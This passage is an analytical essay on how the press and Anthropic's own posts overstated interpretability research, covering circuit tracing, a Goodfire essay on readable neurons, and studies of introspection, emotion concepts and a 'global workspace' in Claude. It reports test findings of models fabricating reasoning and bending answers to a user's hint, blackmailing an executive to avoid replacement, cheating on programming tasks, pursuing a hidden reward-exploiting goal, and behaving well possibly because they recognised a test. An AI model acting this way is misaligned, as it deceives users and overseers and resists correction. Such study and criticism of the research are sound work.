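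An earlier version of that paper concluded that the tested models choose the rhyme as they write it. After reviewers objected, the paper now describes the plan at the line break as "not recovered" rather than "refuted". It estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times the size of the models it tested, and larger models may plan more.

The results from Gemma-3-27B make Anthropic's account of Claude more believable. The other results are a reason not to assume that language models in general plan whole lines of verse.

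### The made-up calculation

Chatbots often write out their reasoning before they answer, but the written steps don't always match what happened inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude's written steps on maths problems with graphs of its internal computation. For the square root of 0.64, the steps matched the graph, which included the square root of 64. For the cosine of 23,423, which Claude can't calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

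In the third problem, Claude had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. According to the graph, Claude worked backwards from the hint. It divided 4 by 5 and gave the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's steps changed to reach the new one.

The evidence for the third case is stronger because anyone can see that the answers follow the hint, even without trusting the graph. The second case depends on researchers not finding a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues warned that they couldn't rule out a computation their method had missed, such as a guess based on which cosines are most common. Anthropic left this warning out of its post and wrote that its techniques revealed "no evidence at all" of the calculation.

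VentureBeat used the word "lies" in its headline, and Kahn wrote in Fortune that Claude was "capable of lying" to please a user. Lindsey and colleagues had called the calculator case "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth. Lying requires believing that a statement is false and wanting someone else to accept it, and the experiment tested for neither. Anthropic's post doesn't use the word "lie" either, but it describes catching Claude "in the act" of making up "fake reasoning", so the headline was fairly close to the company's own description.

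Kahn also attached the made-up calculation to an easy question that Claude could answer almost instantly, when in the paper it was the hard question. The mistake may have come from another example, in which Claude correctly added 36 and 59. The graph showed one path estimating the size of the sum and another finding its last digit, but when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1.

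### What the post left out

Lindsey and colleagues put their main caveats before the paper's case studies. They wrote that attribution graphs had given them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples were successes, which they called "undoubtedly a biased sample", and even in those they had explained only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

The post also has a paragraph on the method's limits, between the summary of the findings and the detailed examples. According to the post, the method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation, some of what the researchers see may be an artefact of their tools, and understanding a short prompt takes a few hours of human work. That time estimate is slightly more cautious than the paper's, which is one to two hours plus time for testing.

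But the post doesn't mention the quarter of prompts or the half of poems. It describes "some of the most striking" findings, so readers could guess that Anthropic picked its best examples, but not that most attempts failed to give a satisfying explanation.

Anthropic's post also makes some claims more strongly than the paper does. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that Claude "often" activates features for possible rhymes before starting a line, while the post says Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead". On the Dallas question, the post describes Claude as combining two facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response", but the paper describes two-step reasoning alongside a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin.

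The most important difference is about safety. Anthropic told the public that tracing Claude's reasoning "opens up new possibilities for auditing AI systems", and that the methods might "with future refinement" reveal concerning thought processes. Lindsey and colleagues shared that hope but warned against overstating the method's readiness. They saw a "very significant likelihood" that it would miss the computation that mattered for safety.

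### From the post to the news

VentureBeat, Fortune and TIME all covered the research on the day of the announcement, and all three included limits. Most of these were the ones in the post:

| Limit | Paper | Anthropic's post | VentureBeat | Fortune | TIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains only part of the computation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Takes a lot of human work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
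| Doesn't explain changes in attention | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Found planned words in about half of poems | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Uses examples chosen from successes | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The VentureBeat reporter had evidently looked at the biology paper, because the story quotes sentences from it that aren't in the post. The quarter figure is in the same paper, so lack of access doesn't fully explain its omission. VentureBeat also repeated the post's contrast between reasoning and memorised associations without mentioning the shortcut. One of the story's closing cautions, that knowing a model's representations "doesn't tell us how it uses them", fits the 2024 research better, since circuit tracing was an attempt to find out how a model uses its representations.

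Kahn described planning more cautiously than Anthropic did. In his Fortune story, he limited the claim to "certain kinds of tasks" and explained that the method can't follow the shifts in attention that may be critical to an answer. But he opened with a "fundamental breakthrough" in understanding "exactly how" language models work, and suggested that the findings probably apply to most other models, which the later tests on rhyme don't support.

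Perrigo's article in TIME has the opposite problem. Its headline is restrained, but it overstates the method, saying that researchers could see "in perfect HD" which features and circuits were active and that "every computational step is laid bare". That description is true of the raw numbers, which developers could always record, but the features and circuits come from an imperfect substitute for the model. Perrigo later quotes Anthropic's admission that it captures only a fraction of the computation.

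MIT Technology Review ran the headline *Anthropic can now track the bizarre inner workings of a large language model* and wrote below it that the findings challenge "some basic assumptions" about how the technology works. "Can now track" implies a general ability, but the method had worked well on about one prompt in four.

The outlets also differed in how they described Claude's handling of languages. Lindsey and colleagues found a mixture of shared and language-specific features, with English as something like the default. VentureBeat quoted the researchers on this mixture, while MIT Technology Review, as quoted by a reader in a forum discussion started by otter (2025), described Claude as working out an answer with language-neutral components and then picking a language for its reply. That simplification is fair, but it omits the special role of English.

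The trade press repeated the announcement's language. *Anthropic Develops AI 'Microscope' to Reveal the Hidden Mechanics of LLM Thought* (Waters, 2025) kept Anthropic's word "microscope". TechSpot wrote that the company had used circuit tracing "to spy on Claude's inner workings".

### Is "reading thoughts" a fair summary?

There is a good case for calling this mind reading. The researchers found the concept of Texas inside the model, although neither the question about Dallas nor Claude's answer mentioned it. When they replaced it with California, Claude gave the capital of California. They could also see two likely endings for a line of verse before Claude had written the line's first word, and they found cases where Claude's account of its reasoning was false. This is close to what people ordinarily mean by reading a mind, which is finding out what someone is thinking but hasn't said,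 even when they say something different. The researchers explained only part of the computation, but people don't expect mind reading to include a full account of what happens in the brain.

The word "reading" is harder to defend than "thoughts". A person who can read a language can open most books in it and tell whether a given sentence is in them. Circuit tracing often gave no satisfying explanation, and the researchers couldn't conclude that something was absent just because the method didn't show it. In the cosine problems, they also knew roughly what they were looking for. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged that finding nothing would be only weak evidence that a model was safe.

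That weakness means the answer is no, because the main reason to read an AI's mind is to check that it isn't hiding anything. "Tracing some of the steps behind some answers" would have been accurate, though it would make a poor headline. Anthropic gave a short and accurate description in its information sheet for businesses, saying that researchers can "to some limited degree" work out what models are "thinking".

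## How does a claim spread without a press release?

On 15 October 2026, the interpretability startup Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on its website. In the essay, Nick Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argued that people can read most of the neurons in today's language models directly, without first training an SAE to untangle them. The essay is nearly 26,000 words long, and the technical paper behind it didn't appear until November, but the essay made headlines in China on 16 October and in the United States and Britain within five days of publication.

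Part of the appeal was that Cammarata was taking back his own conclusion. In 2020 he and Chris Olah, who now leads Anthropic's interpretability research, co-wrote *Zoom In*, a paper that helped persuade the field that networks pack unrelated concepts into single neurons.

### The neuron for cats and cars

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014, fires on both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a shape they share, a sharp V that opens outwards. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese news story about the essay, adds that foxes' faces and rising flames also activate the neuron, while rounded shapes suppress it.

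Researchers had missed the V partly because of their tools. To study a neuron, they used to generate an image that activated it as strongly as possible. The training photographs included so many cats and dogs that this process tended to add whiskers and fur, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, from the technology site Leiphone (雷峰网). Cammarata kept the generated images closer to real ones and also looked at what suppressed each neuron most.

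Any two pictures have something in common, so the V shape would be a weak explanation if it covered only cats and cars. The foxes, flames and round objects make it more convincing, though Cammarata may have based the description on such images.

A compression experiment is better evidence because it tests what the older theory predicts. If a network combines unrelated things when it runs short of neurons, removing neurons should leave the rest responding to unrelated things. Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the model. The ten neurons were still interpretable but covered broader shapes. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced separate detectors for curves at different angles. But this was an early layer that handles simple shapes, which may be easier to merge than ideas.

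Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalisation, in which a neuron grows offshoots as a tree branch does. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then spread to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

A chain like this can connect almost anything. Leiphone gives the example of a neuron whose responses run from rapeseed flowers to broccoli, by way of yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields. To tell a real pattern from a plausible story, researchers have to predict how a neuron will respond to text nobody has tried.

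### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata's main evidence about language models comes from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts the two signs, or "poles", separately. In preliminary audits, he and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of poles had one main job and about 7% had two related jobs. They did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

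According to a long footnote, these numbers are rough because they depend on what counts as "one thing" and on how many weak activations the auditor includes. For example, a Titanic neuron activates most strongly on the ship and more weakly on other voyages and steam engines. AIZI had raised the same difficulty about Anthropic's bridge feature. Cammarata writes that a single score isn't very important, but that early reviewers "felt unanchored" when a draft left it out.

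In the audit, AI agents proposed a function for each neuron, checked its connections and looked for counterexamples. To test the descriptions of 200 randomly chosen neurons, agents used them to write new text that should activate each neuron and similar text that shouldn't. DeepTech reports that 76% of the texts meant to activate a neuron did so strongly, against 11% of the others. Descriptions that merely rationalised old examples would not do this well. However, the 76% covers only descriptions that the researchers could properly evaluate, and a description can predict many new cases but still miss part of what a neuron does.

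Cammarata labels the whole essay "informal" and a "working hypothesis" at the top of the page, and he begins the summary with "I think" and "I've come to believe". By the end of the summary's second paragraph, he drops the hedges and writes that neural networks "are already clean". Readers could quote him accurately as either tentative or certain.

### Five days in October

An OpenAI researcher who posts on X as roon called the essay a "major moment in scientific history". In Leiphone's translation, roon added that people could finally turn AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, into "normal science". Cammarata's summary had used that phrase for studying neurons and circuits, which might help with alignment but doesn't by itself achieve it.

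Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also praised the essay, Landymore (2026) reported in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, for the website Futurism. Landymore linked to roon's and Altman's posts on X. The long number in each link encodes the time of posting, which was 15:42 UTC on 15 October for roon and 16:22 UTC the next day for Altman.

Both Chinese stories came out before Altman's praise, so it can't have prompted them, though Leiphone's did quote roon. DeepTech published its story on the web portal Sina at 02:05 UTC on 16 October, under a headline saying that a former OpenAI researcher had found that "90%" of neurons' functions could be explained. Leiphone followed at 11:33 with a headline that begins, in rough translation, "Everything overturned!" and declares that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible.

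The English-language headlines came after the weekend. Futurism's headline about an "explosive document" appeared on 19 October, the same day MIT Technology Review published an article on the "explosive claim that's upended the AI world". *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of the MIT Technology Review article on the site Newsroom America, explains some of the excitement. Over the summer, the public had learned that AI agents from leading companies had broken containment and disrupted the internet, often without the companies noticing, and the industry badly wanted better ways to monitor its systems.

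Readers' summaries went beyond the essay in small ways. One researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year, although Cammarata had called it an informal essay. Futurism's subheading credited "industry figures" with the phrase about scientific history, but the article attributed it to one researcher.

The headline of IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (20 October 2026) described Cammarata as having "helped prove" that AI was a tangled black box. Cammarata writes in his essay that he and others had misread the evidence, so by his account they hadn't proved it.

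### Where the 90% and the 99% came from

Both figures are in the summary that opens the essay, but they apply to different kinds of model. The 99% figure is for an image recognition model. When Cammarata first studied InceptionV1, he found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He later trained a version with a more modern design, on the same data and at the same size, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

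Leiphone's article correctly ties the figure to the last layer of modern vision models. Its headline applies the figure to "AI" in general, and the article opens with a remark about "large models" putting cats and cars in the same category. Most people who saw the headline would have assumed it was about chatbots.

DeepTech's 90% is the estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B. It is the share of poles with one main job, not the share that the researchers could explain, which is about 97% because it also includes poles with two related jobs. The headline therefore understated Cammarata's claim, but it also left out that the estimate was preliminary and came from one model.

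The body of DeepTech's story was more careful than the essay's summary. In the summary, Cammarata mentions that his 2023 project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, then gives the new figure of 90% in the next paragraph. DeepTech warned readers not to compare the two, because the models, tools and standards were different. It also pointed out that nobody had independently reproduced the results, and that one essay can't overturn the evidence for the older theory.

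### The critics

MIT Technology Review quoted three sceptics, whose objections *Media Monitor* paraphrases. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organisation, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK used its subheading to report Nanda's other objection that Cammarata was stretching the word "readable" too far.

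"A hunch" seems too harsh for the claims about single neurons, given the compression experiment and the test on 200 neurons. It fits the larger claim about the field's outlook much better.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right. Someone could know what nearly every neuron responds to and still have little idea why a model gave a particular answer, because that depends on how the neurons interact. There is no agreed way to measure how much of a model people understand, so Hilton's figure is at least as uncertain as Cammarata's.

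Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far. He said the news was not a full solution and that it remained an open question how much combinations of neurons matter, which is close to Hilton's objection.

### What researchers have found since

Goodfire's technical paper came out on 10 November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. Cammarata is a co-author.

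To test sparsity, researchers used a model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. For each token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%.

The sparsity figures came from that one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need if their loss may rise by the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons for each token because it is much bigger. This doesn't show that the neurons are unreadable.

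Support for Cammarata also came from outside Goodfire, adding to Arora and colleagues' earlier comparison of neurons with SAEs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron was active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the Gospel writer John. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron was adding the name "John" to the output.

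Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that added one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another wouldn't count toward that figure.

Readable neurons may still be less useful than the headlines implied. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text, as SAE features had been in Google DeepMind's test. The neurons roughly matched trained methods at steering, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model.

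testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, admired Goodfire's two publications but compared them with the field's original purpose, which included anticipating dangerous behaviour before anyone sees it. People outside the big laboratories also can't tell whether the methods work on models whose designs are secret.

### The work of a press release

A university press release highlights a finding, gives reporters a reason to care and includes a quotation, and the scientists approve the wording. For Cammarata's essay, several people shared these jobs. He highlighted the findings himself in the opening summary, the source of both headline percentages. Roon supplied the reason to care and the best quotation. Anyone could repeat or strengthen Cammarata's claims without his approval, and his public correction reached MIT Technology Review's readers four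 days after the essay appeared.

In the British health studies, news stories tended to repeat the press release's claims. In this case, two reporters worked from the same long essay on the same day and chose different numbers about different models. Two stories are too few to show a pattern, but a release would probably have given both reporters the same figure.

The lack of a release also helped English-language reporters, who came to Cammarata's essay four or five days late and could draw on critics who had read it and responded in public. Reporters who covered circuit tracing on the day of its announcement didn't have that advantage.

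Endorsements are harder to check than a release. A coder can compare "99% of neurons" with the essay, but the essay contains nothing to compare with "a major moment in scientific history". Endorsements also look independent, but may not be. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. It isn't clear whether the talks had begun by 16 October. If they had, Altman praised the essay while his company was considering a deal with Goodfire.

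## Did the exaggeration start in the laboratory's post or in the newsroom?

Cammarata's essay reached reporters without a press release, but Anthropic published a post with each of its best-known interpretability papers. Comparing the papers, posts and headlines, as the British researchers did for health news, shows that Anthropic supplied most of the mental vocabulary. Most of the exaggeration about how new the research was, and how much it explained, first appeared in news stories, though some of it probably came from interviews with the researchers.

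The comparison covers five Anthropic announcements. The first two, on features in 2024 and circuit tracing in 2025, dealt with concepts and computation. The later three dealt with introspection, emotion and a "workspace" for thoughts, which sound mental even in technical language.

### Introspection

Language models learn from text in which people describe their own thoughts, so a chatbot can talk convincingly about its inner life without having any access to it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tried to distinguish real access from imitation by inserting a concept into Claude's activations and asking whether Claude noticed it.

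In one test, he recorded Claude's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a comparison prompt. He then added the difference to Claude's activations while asking if it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed one related to loudness or shouting. It said this before the change had affected anything it wrote, so it couldn't have found the answer by reading its own text, whereas Golden Gate Claude could have noticed its fixation by reading a few sentences it had written about the bridge.

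Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named an injected concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the right layer and strength. None of the commercial models reported one in 100 trials without an injection.

In the abstract, Lindsey called Claude's introspective ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". He warned that Claude may have made up details of its answers, such as a remark that a thought felt "overly intense". He also said he had cherry-picked the prompts and injection strengths for the showcased examples, though good examples weren't hard to find. By his own definition, introspection requires the model to represent a state as its own before reporting it. He had only indirect evidence of this, so even the word "introspective" in the title goes a little further than the experiments support.

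The 20% figure describes one test rather than a fixed ability. *Latent Introspection*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a similar experiment on an open Qwen model, which normally denied that anyone had injected a concept. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection works, the model's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false alarms.

Axios' *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025) has a cautious headline, but the article opens with the claim that Claude is learning to express how it actually thinks. VentureBeat's headline was about scientists hacking Claude's brain, but the story gave the 20% figure in the fifth paragraph and again in a subheading. Its opening sentence describes Claude pausing before it answers. This dramatic touch fits badly with Lindsey's emphasis, later in the article, on how immediately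 Claude reported the injection.

Other headlines dropped the word "sometimes". Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'* includes it in the text of the article. Brodsky's *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts*, written for IBM's website, explains that the effect appeared rarely. Briefly's *AI is becoming introspective*, a headline that a news aggregator copied from another outlet, extends a result about Claude to AI in general.

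### Emotion

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026) reported internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's accompanying post of the same title (2026), the researchers listed 171 words for emotions, had Claude write stories about characters who felt each one, and recorded its activations as it read the stories back. This gave them a pattern for each emotion. When a user mentioned taking a dose of Tylenol, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger as the dose became more dangerous.

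Steering showed that the patterns affect behaviour. In a set of artificial scenarios, an early version of the model worked as an email assistant and learned that a company planned to replace it. It blackmailed an executive 22% of the time. Raising the "desperate" pattern increased that rate, and raising "calm" reduced it. Raising "desperate" also made the model cheat more often on impossible programming tasks, in some cases while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

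Anthropic put the main caveat in the second paragraph of the post, where it said that none of this shows whether language models feel anything. In 2024 it did not state the main limitations until near the end.

Despite the caveat, Genetic Literacy Project's *AI with human feelings?* (2026) has a headline in which Claude "edges closer" to human feelings. The site, which covers agriculture and biomedicine, was republishing part of a WIRED article about "digital representations" of emotions. The researchers had no measure of feeling, so they couldn't have found that Claude was getting closer to it. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?* was more careful, putting "emotions" in quotation marks in the headline and using the phrase "something like emotion" below it.

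Anthropic also defended its use of human terms. It argued that when its researchers describe a model as acting "desperate", they mean a measurable pattern with demonstrable effects, and that people who avoid such words may fail to understand what the model does. This is a good argument for using the word in a laboratory, where anyone can look up the pattern, but a weaker one for using it in a headline, because most readers know only its ordinary meaning.

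Some outside experts doubt that the word "emotion" fits even in the technical sense. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Gross (2026) argues that emotions have two main functions in living things: interpreting a situation, and reorganising attention, motivation and the speed of decisions in response. Gross finds partial support for the first function in Anthropic's results. The evidence for the second is mixed, since the patterns change what Claude writes without the wider reorganisation. Human emotions also lack the consistent neural signatures that Anthropic found in Claude.

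The dispute is partly over definitions. Anthropic uses "functional emotions" for behaviour modelled on human emotion and driven by internal representations, and its experiments support the claim in that sense. Gross requires more than this before using the word "emotions". A reporter who wrote that Claude has functional emotions would have reported Anthropic's claim accurately but been wrong by Gross's standard.

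### A workspace for thoughts

Three months later, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reported that language models keep a small, privileged set of internal representations on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. The idea is borrowed from global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness. In that theory, the brain consists of many specialised systems working in parallel, and a thought becomes conscious when it enters a small shared channel that broadcasts it to the rest.

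The researchers found the patterns with the Jacobian, a mathematical tool that measures how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. For every word in Claude's vocabulary, they looked for the pattern of activity that makes Claude more likely to say that word later. They called the collection of patterns the J-space.

They then tested whether Claude uses it. Given a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude answered 8, and the "spider" pattern was active in the process. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, which suggests that several processes read the same pattern. When the team removed the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions,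 but its performance on multi-step problems dropped to almost nothing.

Anthropic was open about the limits in its post. The J-space holds a few dozen concepts at a time and accounts for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. The method captures it only approximately and misses any concept that takes more than one token to write. Anthropic also said the experiments don't show that Claude has experiences, though it argued that they bear on "access consciousness", a philosophers' term for information that a mind can report and reason with, whether or not having it feels like anything.

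Anthropic's post should have qualified its claim that Claude "will tell you what's in the J-space" when asked about its thoughts. "Will" implies that Claude always succeeds, but the post doesn't give a success rate. Nine months earlier, Lindsey had found that Claude noticed injected concepts about one time in five. The tests differed, so the rate may well be higher now.

The headlines concentrated on the mind and the brain:

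- Tahir (2026), in *Anthropic study reveals the hidden 'mind' of Claude AI*, added a subheading about a "brain-like" J-space.
- Tom's Guide's *'We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us'* continues with the news that Claude "has created its own brain space".
- Liu (2026), in *AI开始有意识了吗？*, a story in Chinese business news, asks in the headline whether AI is becoming conscious. The article then identifies this as the point readers are most likely to misunderstand.
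- Gubailovsky, in *Ученые нашли в ИИ-модели Claude структуру, похожую на рабочее пространство сознания*, compares the structure to the workspace of consciousness. The Russian site's description for search engines is stronger and has scientists finding a region that works "like consciousness".

A scoring system based on claims would miss Liu's headline because it is a question rather than a claim. Someone who saw only the headline would still wonder whether Claude was conscious, an issue on which Gurnee and colleagues had taken no position.

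Some of the strongest praise came from outside both the company and the press. Anthropic invited commentaries from several experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who had helped develop global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they describe several rounds of discussion with Lindsey while Anthropic was still revising its report, partly in response to their questions. They called the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". They know the subject better than any reporter, but they also have reason to welcome a result that extends their own theory to machines.

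A Chinese critic blamed Anthropic for the impression that Claude has an inner world. Huxiu's *Anthropic研究发现Claude内部自发组织出类人类意识机制的结构* (2026) describes the choice of theory, the title and the comparisons with people as skilled product storytelling, which in the critic's view drew attention away from a more troubling result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in one safety test, but its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional" as it read the emails. When the researchers switched off the patterns for such words, it sometimes threatened blackmail, so its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test.

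The critic has a point about emphasis, since the blackmail result comes well down the post and none of the headlines above mention it. But Anthropic described the experiment in detail and called the result concerning. Huxiu's summary is also stronger than the post, because it leaves out Anthropic's qualifier that Claude made the threat "some of the time".

### The five announcements compared

Each entry in the table gives the step at which a claim first went beyond the paper. The comparison of mental words uses only titles and headlines, because papers rarely make a claim that matches a word such as "mind". The introspection entry compares the news directly with the paper, and the comparison for the 2026 announcements uses the papers' opening summaries.

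| Announcement | Novelty | How much it covers | Mental words | Benefit to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, May 2024 | News: first look inside "the AI mind" (VentureBeat) | Post: "how millions of concepts are represented" | Post: "Mind" | News: a repair to unsafe code that nobody had tested (TIME) |
| Circuit tracing, March 2025 | News: "fundamental breakthrough" (Fortune) | News: "exactly how" models work (Fortune) | Post: "Thoughts" | Post: new possibilities for auditing, without the paper's warning |
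| Introspection, October 2025 | News: "first rigorous evidence" (VentureBeat) | News: "surprising accuracy" (Axios) | News: "brain" (VentureBeat) | None found |
| Emotion, April 2026 | None found | None found | News: "human feelings" (Genetic Literacy Project) | None found |
| Workspace, July 2026 | None found | News: "some" hidden thoughts became "thoughts" (Martindale) | News: "brain space" (Tom's Guide) | None found |

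News stories were the first to go beyond the paper in ten of the 20 entries, and Anthropic's posts were the first in four. Two of the entries show why these counts alone are not enough to blame the newsroom more than Anthropic.

The "surprising accuracy" in the introspection row is how Axios described Claude's answers to questions about its internal states. Axios didn't give the success rate, which was 20% with no false alarms. That result is surprising, but few people would call it accurate. The article also reported that Claude Opus "can describe how it reasons". Lindsey tested the much simpler task of noticing a planted concept, and noted in the paper that models can fail to describe their own calculations correctly.

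But Axios had interviewed Lindsey, and attributed to him the view that the models were "starting to be introspective, like humans". His direct quotes are milder and describe functions that people have historically thought of as very human. The exaggeration may have begun in the conversation, in the reporter's paraphrase or in both. The British researchers compared documents, so they couldn't tell these possibilities apart either.

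The exaggeration about circuit tracing's value for safety began with Anthropic. Its post left out the researchers' warning that the method was quite likely to miss what mattered for safety, and cited a separate experiment to support the company's hopes for auditing. In that experiment, researchers had trained a version of Claude with the hidden goal of exploiting biases in the system that graded its answers. Claude was reluctant to admit this goal, but interpretability methods revealed features for it.

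The experiment is evidence that features can expose a hidden goal, but not that circuit tracing would find one researchers didn't already know about. Anthropic did say that the methods needed refinement, so the sentence is defensible on its own. The exaggeration comes from describing the encouraging experiment and leaving out the discouraging warning.

### Where "mind", "thoughts" and "brain" came from

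Anthropic was inconsistent from the start about putting mental words in quotation marks. In its May 2024 post, it left *Mind* unquoted in the title but put "thinking" in quotation marks when describing the model. Two days later, it put "mind" in quotation marks in the launch post for Golden Gate Claude. The title of the 2025 post has *thoughts* unquoted. In that post's summary, Claude *thinks of possible rhyming words*, also unquoted, but the longer account of the same experiment puts "thinking" in quotation marks.

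By July 2026 Anthropic had mostly dropped the quotation marks around mental terms. It wrote that a word could be on Claude's mind, that the J-space revealed its internal thoughts, and that the findings had changed the company's understanding of "how Claude's mind works". Mental terms had also entered the research papers. The titles of the 2024 and 2025 papers referred to monosemanticity, circuits and biology, while later titles referred to introspective awareness, emotion concepts and a global workspace. The table therefore assigns no mental words to Anthropic after 2025, because a post that repeats a term from the paper can't count as exaggeration.

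Many newsrooms were more careful than the company to put quotation marks around words like "mind". Axios did so in the first sentence of its 2024 story. Tahir did the same in the headline two years later, as Martindale did with "thoughts" and Liu with the Chinese word for "brain". Quotation marks can mean either that the word is the company's or that the reporter doesn't intend it literally, and a headline has no room to explain which.

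The word "brain" came mostly from newsrooms. In its posts on features, Golden Gate Claude, circuit tracing, emotion and the workspace, Anthropic used it only for people, though it encouraged the comparison by writing about neurons, microscopes and neuroscience. VentureBeat reported that the introspection research used the term "brain damage" for the effect of too strong an injection. Replacing "mind" with "brain" suggests an anatomy that scientists could map, so the 2024 Axios headline made the research sound more complete than it was. Even so, the substitution doesn't clearly make a claim stronger, since a brain is a physical organ and a mind is what does the thinking.

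Newsrooms also added words that implied a motive. VentureBeat's headline on circuit tracing said Claude "secretly" plans ahead and sometimes lies. Claude did plan rhymes without writing the plans out, but "secretly" implies that it wanted to hide them, which the experiment didn't test. Anthropic later used similar language itself when its workspace post described Claude "privately noticing" that it was in a test.

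Researchers also describe models in mental terms in interviews. Lindsey told Scientific American that "everything in the model's head" is messy and entangled. A reporter would find it hard to write up such an interview without mental terms, and a story that avoided them might misrepresent how the researchers understand their own work.

Not everyone in the field accepts that understanding. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that AI is an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms. Mitchell wants researchers to adapt the methods psychologists use on babies and animals, who can't explain themselves in words. The podcast episode also discusses a horse from the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic, as a warning against judging ability by performance alone. Anthropic's experiments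 test more than performance because they change the model's internal state and check the effect, but they don't settle which human word best describes that state.

### What the comparison can't show

The sample is only five announcements from one company, chosen because they were famous. Announcements with striking titles are more likely to become famous, so these cases are weak evidence of how often interpretability research is exaggerated in general. The coder knew whether each sentence came from Anthropic or a newspaper, and no second person repeated the coding.

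The count is also biased in the company's favour. Each announcement had one main post but several news stories, and one overstated story is enough for an entry to be marked "News". If, for illustration, every text had a 20% chance of overstating a given point, at least one of five independent stories would overstate it 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), compared with 20% for the single post. One would therefore expect most entries to be marked "News" even if reporters were no more prone to exaggerate than Anthropic.

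The papers are an imperfect baseline because Anthropic's researchers wrote them. If they overstated a result, as Gross believes they may have done with emotion, the comparison doesn't count people who repeated it accurately as exaggerating.

The table is better evidence about individual phrases than about who was to blame for the exaggeration. "Mind" was in the 2024 post before any newspaper used it, and Anthropic didn't call Claude's network a brain in its posts. Neither observation depends on how many stories each announcement received.

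### Do reporters repeat what companies tell them?

Critics of AI journalism have long complained that companies set its agenda. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate?*, found that nearly 60% of British news articles about AI centred on industry products, announcements or initiatives. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. The study predates ChatGPT and covers AI news of every kind. Interpretability stories may follow the same pattern, but the study did not measure them specifically.

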